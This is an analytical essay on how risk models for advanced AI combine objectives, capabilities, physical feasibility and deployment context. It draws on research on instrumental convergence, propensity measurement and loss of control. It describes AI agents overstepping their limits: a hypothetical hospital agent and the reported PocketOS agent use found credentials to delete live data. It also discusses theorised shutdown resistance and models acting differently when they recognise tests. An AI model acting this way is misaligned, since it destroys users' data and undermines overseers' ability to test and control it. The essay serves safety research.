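# The structure of risk models for advanced AI: the factors they include and omit

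## What a risk model is and the four factors it can contain

A risk model is an explicit account of how a source of danger could lead to a stated harm. Engineers have used such models in nuclear power and aerospace since the middle of the twentieth century. In the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, assigned each a probability, and used these to calculate how likely the accident was. Researchers and regulators now want comparable models for advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as large language models and the agents that companies build from them to carry out long tasks with software tools. The harms range from a failed computer service to human extinction. Models of these harms usually include one or more of four factors: what the system aims at, what it can do, what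 the physical world allows, and where and how people deploy it.

The method does not carry over easily to general-purpose AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor component fails, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody listed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that developers of the most advanced models are to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define that phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that risk modelling itself has no universally accepted definition, and that people who work on AI put less weight on numbers than is usual in other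 fields.

### Scenarios, then estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits risk modelling into two steps. The modeller first builds scenarios, which lay out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm. The modeller then estimates how likely each scenario is and how bad the harm would be. The idea goes back to the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

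Suppose an AI agent maintains the software and databases of a group of hospitals. The harm is an outage in which staff at most of the group's sites cannot open patient records for days. In one scenario, an update fails on a Friday night. The agent has been told to wait for a human engineer, but it finds a password that lets it reset the database directly, and it does so. The reset wipes both the live records and the backup, which is on the same storage. Every hospital in the group reads from that one database.

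This story has the parts that Touzet and colleagues ask for in a well-formed scenario: an initiating hazard, the conditions already in place, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. The barriers here are the order to wait, the limits on the password, and the backup. If any had held, the records would have stayed available or been restored quickly.

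Estimates can be numbers, broad bands or plain words. The UK's National Risk Register sorts threats from pandemics to cyberattacks into categories of likelihood and impact. Touzet and colleagues prefer numbers where possible, because people can compare them and correct them as evidence comes in, but they warn that people trust a precise-looking figure more than they should. Analysts have to work out the scenario before they estimate the risk. An analyst who does not know that the backup shares storage with the live records will treat the loss of both as two independent events and badly underestimate the chance of a long outage. Fault trees and Bayesian networks are common tools for keeping track of such dependencies.

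Many AI risk models go no further than describing scenarios. These models are still useful because a critic can challenge each step in a scenario separately, but a hospital group cannot use them to decide whether its money is better spent on backups or on closer review of the agent's work.

Other things that people offer in place of a risk model lack the chain altogether. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large catalogue of risks, with many overlapping entries. It is useful for finding hazards but doesn't explain how any of them leads to harm. Developers often publish capability test scores as their main evidence about risk, but Touzet and colleagues object that such scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A test may establish that the hospital agent can delete a database, but not whether it ever would, whether the deletion would spread, or how long the repair would take. A bare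 probability, such as a forecaster's figure for an AI catastrophe by some date, leaves out the steps that lead to the harm, so nobody can tell which assumption to check or which safeguard would lower the figure.

### Outcome, pathway and factor

A risk model's outcome is the harm it describes. A pathway is one causal route to that outcome. The failed update is one pathway to the records outage, and a ransomware attack or a fire in the data centre would be others. A factor, or driver, is a condition that raises or lowers the chance of the outcome, often through several pathways.

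The first factor is the system's objective, which is what it is trying to bring about, as far as a goal explains its behaviour. Often no goal explains it well, and it is more useful to describe the system's propensity, meaning how often it tends to behave in a given way under given conditions, for whatever reason. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ties propensity to what a system does in real deployment, with ordinary prompts and the safety mechanisms switched on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word for both how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine control, which makes goals relevant again. In the hospital example, this factor concerns whether the agent tends to take forbidden shortcuts.

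Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to do a task and gives it suitable tools. The *Playbook* measures capability under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, so it is an upper limit on what the system can do, while propensity describes what the system usually does within that limit. An agent may be able to work around an access check but almost never do so. The hospital agent is capable of the shortcut if it can find the password, write the right command and get past whatever checks exist.

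Physical feasibility covers materials, energy, time, infrastructure and the laws of nature. It applies to software too, because software runs on machines in physical locations. It includes whether one fault can reach every site. If each hospital keeps its own records on its own servers, the agent has to repeat the damage at each site, and staff have a chance to notice after the first.

Deployment context is how people use a system and the environment it works in. It includes affordances (the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world), permissions (authorisations to use those affordances) and safeguards. For an agent that works with a records database, a network connection to the database is an affordance, the right to alter it is a permission, and a required review before the agent changes live systems is a safeguard. The same language model in a plain chat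 window could not delete a record, which is a good reason to follow Jackson and colleagues and assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

Breaking the question up this way also shows where people disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes experts' widely differing opinions about the risk of loss of control to disagreements over future capabilities, propensities and deployment.

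Two real incidents resemble the hospital case. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, lost its production database to an AI coding agent. According to the founder's account, relayed in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token that the company had created for a narrow purpose but that carried broad permissions, and used it to delete a storage volume. The cloud provider's interface didn't ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the most recent copy elsewhere was months old.

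The answer to all four questions is the bad one here, at least by the founder's account. The agent also wrote an explanation that listed the safety rules it had broken. In it, *‘No warning, no confirmation’* in The Indian Express reports, the agent said that it had guessed instead of verifying. The explanation is weak evidence of a propensity because the agent wrote it on request after the event, and one deletion cannot show how often the agent would do the same again.

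The other incident involved no AI agent. In April 2025, engineers at Oracle Health, which runs patient records for the US hospital chain Community Health Systems, mistakenly deleted storage attached to a key database during maintenance. NBC Miami's *Oracle engineers caused dayslong software outage at U.S. hospitals* reports that the outage lasted five days and cites a count of 45 hospitals. Staff went back to paper, and the chain said that its services continued with "no material impact". This accident shows that the outcome in the hospital example is physically possible and that a hospital group can recover from it.

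### How the choice of outcome changes the model

People can recover from such an outage, but not from the outcomes that worry many AI researchers most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future and any way to regain it. Each needs its own argument. A model of extinction, like a model of the outage, has to explain how a disaster starts and spreads. It also has to explain why every attempt to stop the disaster fails and why nobody survives or adapts. These extra steps are hard to establish because people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and much of the argument depends on what is physically feasible. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption supports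 the early steps of the argument but not the later ones.

Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster. In the sequence Sienicki and Sienicki sketch, people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to act, and eventually have no realistic way to reverse the arrangement. A modeller of this pathway would focus less on energy and materials than on whether institutions can still replace the AI systems they rely on.

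Small differences in how "loss of control" is defined also matter. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The EU Code defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that ignores a stop command for an hour, until an engineer cuts its access, arguably meets the EU definition but clearly not the stricter one. Two teams could therefore agree on every fact and still publish very different estimates for "loss of control". The stricter definition is more useful for questions about catastrophe, but meeting it does not imply extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that scenarios in which control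 is impossible to regain vary in severity and will not always end in catastrophe.

### Misuse and misalignment

A harmful aim can come from the AI system or from the people using it. Misalignment is a conflict between a system's objectives or propensities and what its developers, its users or society intend. Misuse is harm that people intentionally use an AI system to cause. The hospital agent would be misaligned if it wiped the records to finish its update. An extortionist who stole an administrator's login and told the agent to wipe them would be misusing it, though the nurses would lose the same records.

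In misuse, the four factors attach to different things. The objective belongs to a person, so the model needs to cover who has a motive and what means they already possess, which is called threat modelling. Capability is judged relative to existing tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets its thresholds at the level where access to a model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm compared with those tools. The system's own propensities still count, chiefly its tendency to refuse or comply. But as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and anyone with access to an agent that faithfully follows every instruction can use it to cause harm.

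Misuse can lead to loss of control as well as to ordinary crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that someone might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers usually associate loss of control with misalignment, although it can have other causes. The paper also describes a common third category, structural risks, which arise from the way institutions and many systems interact.

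Harm can occur without anyone having a harmful aim. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) distinguishes harm through competence from harm through incompetence and highlights mixtures of the two, such as a system that plans well but understands side effects badly, and so executes an unsafe plan efficiently. The PocketOS deletion looks like such a mixture. A risk model that covered only the agent's goals would probably have missed it, so the first factor should include propensities as well as objectives.

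### Necessary factors and sufficient sets

A factor is necessary if the outcome cannot occur without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that "would need to be present" for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. It adds that capabilities alone are not sufficient. It later says the same three factors "would allow" such scenarios, which is a different claim, since a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. The *Playbook* reports no clear consensus on which particular capabilities and propensities loss of control requires.

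Whether a factor is necessary also depends on whether the claim is about a pathway or an outcome. The Friday-night scenario requires the agent to take a forbidden shortcut, but the records outage can happen without that shortcut, as when the Oracle engineers caused an outage through a slip. Calling a factor necessary for an outcome means claiming that every pathway to the outcome includes it, which is a strong claim when there are many pathways.

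A sufficient set of factors is a matter of prediction. A set is sufficient if, once its values are known, no further factor changes the prediction much. Write Y for the outcome, O for objectives and propensities, and C for capabilities. Then O and C form a sufficient set if, for any further factor X,

P(Y | O, C, X) ≈ P(Y | O, C).

If we already know the objectives and capabilities, learning X leaves the probability of the outcome about the same. This is weaker than logical sufficiency, where a sufficient condition guarantees the result. A sufficient set here may leave the outcome quite uncertain, as long as no other fact would reduce the uncertainty much.

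A set of factors can be sufficient to predict an outcome without including every factor necessary for it, and it can include factors that are not necessary. The agent cannot wipe the records unless the servers have electricity, but no one puts electricity in the model because the servers nearly always have it, so it does not help distinguish a risky hospital group from a safe one. A thinly staffed night shift is not necessary for a long outage, but including it may change the prediction a good deal.

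Refuting the claim that objectives and capabilities are enough requires two cases with the same objectives and capabilities but clearly different risks. Naming another necessary condition, such as electricity, would not refute it. Suppose the same agent is deployed in two hospital groups. In one, an engineer reviews every change to live systems and each site keeps a separate backup. In the other, the agent works without review on a single shared database. If the chance of a long outage differs much between them, then objectives and capabilities are not a sufficient set of factors for that outcome.

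A defender of the small model can answer that a sufficiently capable agent that wanted the shortcut badly enough would obtain the access it lacked, so the deployment context would no longer matter. That seems unlikely for a maintenance agent of modest ability, but it is harder to dismiss for a system that can outmanoeuvre the people who set its permissions. The same two factors might therefore be enough for some outcomes and systems but fall well short for others.

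## Objectives and behavioural tendencies

Whether an AI agent would work around the limits people set for it depends partly on its objectives. Risk models include objectives because knowing an agent's goal helps people predict its behaviour in untested situations. Suppose engineers have watched the hospital agent get past two particular access checks. They can conclude little from those incidents alone about how it would respond to a check of a different design. But if they have good grounds to think the agent is trying to finish every update on time, they can predict that it will look for a way past the new check too, and stop looking once the update is done.

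Nobody can observe an AI system's goals directly. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, would pursue. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, an observer can expect it to pursue that goal. If they built it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Failing both, an observer can ask which intermediate steps would help with almost any goal. Developers of today's systems do not copy brains, and they cannot simply write a goal into a large language model. They adjust its parameters until its outputs score well. Much of the theoretical case for worrying about objectives therefore rests on two general theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

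### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Better planning makes the agent more likely to reach its goal but does not in itself change the goal, so a very intelligent agent could have a goal that people find pointless or horrible.

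Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would defeat this objection, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. An agent might have another desire that overrides its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

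The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The thesis also does not imply that a trained system is likely to have a strange or hostile goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people unjustifiably move from this claim about possibility to a much stronger claim about the systems developers will probably build.

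In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises and then sets aside two doubts that matter a good deal for trained systems. The first is that most technology performs tasks without wanting anything, so it is unclear why an intelligent system must have desires at all. The second is that if developers train a system for a task, it is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. According to the orthogonality thesis, a sufficiently intelligent system need not have good aims, but a modeller still has to find out from the system's training and behaviour what aims it has, if any.

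### Instrumental convergence

The other thesis is about means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will develop certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, he presents the argument step by step.

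A robot built to play chess picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It has a strong reason to improve its own software, because the change would make it better at chess from then on. But a botched change could alter its goal, which would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. So it will want to study itself carefully, state its goal precisely and protect that statement from changes. It will also try to make its preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, wasting money without becoming better off. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. And since space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, it will try to acquire them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts.

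Bostrom gives a more guarded version. He claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue self-preservation, the preservation of their goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For a trained system, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. In a wide range of situations, staying in operation or holding more resources would make the goal easier to achieve.
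3. The system recognises this.
4. The gain is worth the cost and risk of trying, and nothing else in the system's goals or training stops it.

Bostrom mostly defends the claim that these means are useful and that an intelligent agent would recognise this. He accepts that they are not always worth pursuing. An agent with powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding, and one with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also disagrees with Omohundro about consistency, arguing that an agent has little reason to make its preferences consistent if it never meets anyone who would exploit the inconsistencies.

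But he argues that a modest goal does not make an agent safe. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. It would have a reason to stop only if checking had some disadvantage for it or if another action had a higher expected value.

It is unclear whether the hospital agent meets even the first condition. It may treat each update as a separate job and have no goal that outlasts it, in which case being shut down after the update would not interfere with its goals. Omohundro's definition also allows that training could counteract a drive, although he thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. Neither thesis includes measurements of how often training produces long-term goals or how well developers can suppress their side effects.

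### Do the two theses use "intelligence" in the same sense?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal (orthogonality). They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. A system that escapes human control needs general intelligence, like a human's but greater, whereas orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

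Müller and Cannon then look for one meaning of "intelligence" that works in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to as well, which makes orthogonality doubtful. Using "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence makes the other premise doubtful instead. Programs that play Go at a superhuman level are no threat, because they consider only moves on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as bribing its opponent or the possibility that someone might switch it off. But Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that could consider those things could not also consider whether winning at Go is worth the harm.

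Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but it would need a standard to judge them by. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by working out which choice leads to more paperclips. It would usually keep its current goal, but it would change it if, for example, a more powerful agent threatened to destroy paperclips unless it did and promised a great many more if it did. The same reasoning applies to the Go player. It can understand the claim that killing people is bad, but the claim is false by its standard if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and if "bad" means "causes suffering", the claim may be true without giving the system a reason to act.

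Häggström concedes that his defence of orthogonality would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and whoever knew them were bound to act on them. The paperclip maker would then give up its goal. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he admits that his argument is partly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible.

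Häggström seems to be right on the narrow question of consistency, because an agent can understand a moral claim without caring about it, as a fraudster may understand that fraud is wrong. However, his reply applies to an agent that judges every possible change by one fixed final goal, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such agents. Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also less reassuring than it may sound, because they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. If they were right, a risk model of the hospital outage would need little change.

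### How strong is the convergence?

Gallow asks how likely a superintelligent agent, Sia, would be to choose a given action if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He treats a desire as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better. Sia takes whichever of n actions has the highest expected value. If her choice were completely unpredictable, each action would have a probability of 1/n, so Gallow counts an action as convergent, in a weak sense, if its probability is higher than 1/n.

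Gallow proves that, in a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each action. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, which is only that some means are likely. But when Gallow turns to probabilities, he finds just three biases. His hypothetical agent, Sia, leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards actions that leave her more choices later.

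To illustrate the last bias, suppose that one door leads to three possible outcomes and another to a single different outcome, and that Sia's desires are equally likely to favour any of the four. She will take the first door three times in four. Gallow warns against treating this as a desire for power, because having more choices is not the same as surviving or holding resources, though the two may overlap in a particular decision. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

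Gallow argues that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. If Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would be irrational. Some people answer that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so this answer assumes knowledge of desires that nobody is supposed to have.

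Other philosophers dispute different parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, so they disagree with both Gallow and Bostrom. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that existing accounts support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI system might want power but not enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors.

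Gallow's result weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for an agent with random desires. It is much less informative about a trained system, whose desires, if it has any, are not random. A company that trains agents on long business tasks may reward persistence and skilful use of whatever access they have, which could make them seek resources more often than an agent with random desires would. Training that penalises unauthorised access could have the opposite effect. A risk model should therefore give power-seeking its own probability, estimated from evidence about the system and the choices it will face, rather than assume that the probability is close to one because the system pursues goals.

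### How training could produce a bad objective

Random desires also poorly explain where a harmful goal would come from. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, Kenton and colleagues (2022), from DeepMind's alignment team, sorted published accounts of existential catastrophe from AI by technical cause and route to harm. They distinguished two main technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

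In specification gaming, the feedback in training rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, if the developer of the hospital agent scores it on how many maintenance tickets it closes, the agent may learn to close tickets without fixing the fault. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct for every case in training, but the agent learns an objective that differs from the intended one in new conditions. Suppose every training exercise used a disposable copy of the database, where a reset was always a good way to clear a fault. An agent that learned to clear faults by any quick means would score as well as one that learned to protect the records, and the two would behave differently only on live data.

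The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better scoring would help with the tickets but not with the resets, where the scores were already right. To fix the resets, the developer would need training cases in which the two objectives lead to different actions.

Kenton and colleagues describe two main routes to harm. The first is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with a bad goal gains influence at people's expense, and the second is interaction among many systems. Power-seeking depends on something like instrumental convergence, so Gallow's criticism applies to it. Interaction can cause harm even if no single system seeks power. The classification helps a modeller separate causes from routes, but it does not give probabilities for either.

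### From inferred goals to measured propensities

Even with a good account of how an agent was trained, several goals usually fit the same behaviour. If the hospital agent resets a live database, it may have been trying to finish on time, or it may have mistaken the database for a test copy. A tester can avoid choosing between these explanations by measuring the agent's propensity to take such actions. This measurement tells us less about how the agent would behave in other situations than an explanation in terms of goals would, but it gives a number that other people can check.

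Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer what they describe as the first formal framework for measuring propensities in AI. They start from a standard model of capability that psychologists developed for exams. A test-taker has an ability θ, and a question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. The probability of a correct answer is

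P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and it rises with ability from there. More ability never hurts.

Propensities often behave differently, because too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system will take the long shot and an overcautious one the certain $10. Their model therefore lets θ stand for a position on a scale, here risk aversion, and gives each task an ideal band from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u:

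P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

One σ term falls when the system has too little of the propensity and the other when it has too much. Two adjustments keep the curve easy to interpret. The first replaces the slope a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. The second multiplies the result by A = 1/σ(a′r)². The probability is then exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to one half at its edges. For the gamble, the band runs from −3 to 1. If a = 1, a system at −1 succeeds every time, a system at 1 about 54% of the time, and a system at 3 about 4% of the time.

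The capability model is the special case in which more of the trait never does harm. The upper limit then goes to infinity, the second σ term and A both go to 1, and a′ returns to a. This leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the exam formula with b_l as the difficulty. Similarly, the lower limit can go to minus infinity. This version seems natural for a tendency such as sabotage, because a system can't have too little of it.

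To estimate a system's θ, the researchers give it many questions with known bands and find the value that makes its successes and failures most likely. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to set the bands according to written scoring guides. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer beyond what one knows). Because the questions were easy, mistakes mostly reflected the propensity and not a lack of ability. They tested twelve language models on the questions, with instructions that ranged from an extreme push in one direction to an equally extreme push in the other.

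For most models and propensities, the measured value followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or higher. One exception was NVIDIA's Nemotron model, which barely responded to instructions on introversion, with a correlation of 0.12. The models also differed when given no instructions. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking.

The researchers then tested whether propensities help predict success. They trained a classifier to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right. Half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, and the model was supposed to recognise this. One version of the classifier used only how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. Another also used the question's demands on ultracrepidarianism. The researchers scored both by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen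 success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| How the models were instructed | Capabilities only | Capabilities and ultracrepidarianism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To hold back | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutrally | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| To overreach | 0.670 | 0.689 |

A repeat of the comparison used six existing benchmarks, none designed around a propensity, and this time added three propensities. When the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen in training, adding the propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068). On questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

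These gains are small and come from predicting correct answers, where one would expect ability to matter most. The classifier's inputs also describe the questions rather than the models' measured positions on the scale, so this is only an indirect test of those measurements. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they left that for future work. Their results support including propensities alongside capabilities in a prediction, but a hospital group could not use them to determine how much weight propensities should have in a model of a records outage.

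### The same system under different conditions

The instructions in that experiment changed the models' measured propensities without changing the models, so a reported propensity is incomplete unless it includes the conditions of measurement. Testers worry most about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that people are testing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found causal evidence that awareness of a test made models take fewer covert actions.

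Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of runs when it believes the task is real and never when it recognises a test. Testers would measure a propensity of 9.8% if it recognised 2% of tests, about 7.9% if it recognised 20.6%, and zero if it recognised them all. The model would look safer as recognition increased, although its behaviour on real work would be the same. A risk model that takes its propensity from tests therefore needs an estimate of how often the AI model recognised them.

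The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the propensity of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to commit sabotage. Such tests are closer to the harms in a risk model than questions about red and blue are. Testers have to deal with evaluation awareness and with the small number of runs they can do. If a tester saw no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital group that gave the agent 10,000 jobs a year could not rule out a hundred incidents, even if the agent behaved at work exactly as it had in the test. The tester also has to decide what counts as a fair opportunity for sabotage, because a model that never starts sabotage might continue it after taking over a job from someone who had.

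### A wrong goal, or noise?

This leaves open whether a system's failures have any goal behind them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) addresses this question by splitting a model's errors into bias and variance. The researchers run a model on the same task many times. Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The paper defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. If the hospital agent wiped the same backup in every run, its incoherence would be low. If it wiped a backup in one run, misread a date in another and stopped halfway through an update in a third, its incoherence would be high.

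The researchers found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across the tasks and models they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Random failures and failures caused by a wrong goal call for different risk models. If failures are mostly random, a term for the agent's objective adds little, and the modeller can use an error rate for each kind of task. Ordinary safeguards should then work well, because random errors are not aimed at weak points in a backup system, and a second check will often catch what the first one missed. If failures come from a wrong goal, the agent may keep trying until it finds a gap, and copies of the same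 agent may all fail in the same way. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would then make the system look much safer than it is.

Bias and variance do not match this distinction perfectly. An agent that relies on an out-of-date manual will make the same mistake every time without having a bad goal, while an agent with a bad goal may behave differently from run to run because its opportunities differ. Its failures could look like noise to anyone unaware of those opportunities. The *Hot Mess* results are a good reason to doubt that long tasks will mostly fail through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but they cannot rule out rare failures of that kind. Even a rare failure might be enough to cause an outcome such as permanent loss of control.

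A single incident like the PocketOS deletion could result from the agent pursuing a goal or guessing badly. Engineers could learn more by rerunning the agent many times from the same starting point while moving the access token or changing the obstacle. An agent that was pursuing a goal should keep finding new routes to the same result. If it had guessed badly, the deletions should become rare or give way to other mistakes.

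## Capabilities

An agent that keeps looking for ways to reach a forbidden result does harm only if it can complete one of them. To include capability in a risk model, the modeller starts with a harmful task, identifies the skills it requires, finds a test of those skills, and sets a threshold score above which the harm is credible enough to act on.

One such capability is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes and maintains copies of itself without help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) divides this into two skills: copying the system's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, and then adapting to the new environment. The system would probably also have to pay for computing power and avoid detection. A tester can set tasks for each skill, and a developer can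 decide in advance which score calls for stronger security.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of this approach. It distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for skills such as hacking or strong manipulation, from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to use its skills for harm. According to Uuk and colleagues, researchers have since published much more on capabilities than on propensities.

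METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, followed these steps with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It focused on two threats, AI that automates AI research and AI that replicates and goes rogue. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It found no risk-critical change in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

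A capability argument rules out a harm because the system is unable to cause it. If a model fails most tasks that would take an expert more than a few hours, it probably can't complete a project that would take an expert weeks. This assumes that the project requires the tested skills, that the test tasks resemble the project, and that the testers saw the model's best performance. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind such tests in any safety plan.

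### What a system could do and what it can reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, traces the causes of an AI system's effects on the world. In Apollo Research's summary, a system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could exhibit, and its affordances determine which of these it can currently exercise. The hospital agent may know how to delete a storage volume but be unable to do so because it has no access to one.

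An agent can sometimes obtain access that nobody meant to give it. The agent at PocketOS, for example, found a token that gave it access to the live data. Its reachable capability, meaning what it could do with the access it had or could get, was much greater than one would expect from its assigned task.

A developer who plans to sell a model to thousands of customers should assess its absolute capability, because some customers will connect it to tools the developer never tried. A hospital group can assess what the agent could reach on the group's network. But the better an agent is at finding passwords and persuading staff, the less these two measures differ.

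### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's testers first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. They fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check whether it had enough tokens (the units of text a model processes) to finish.

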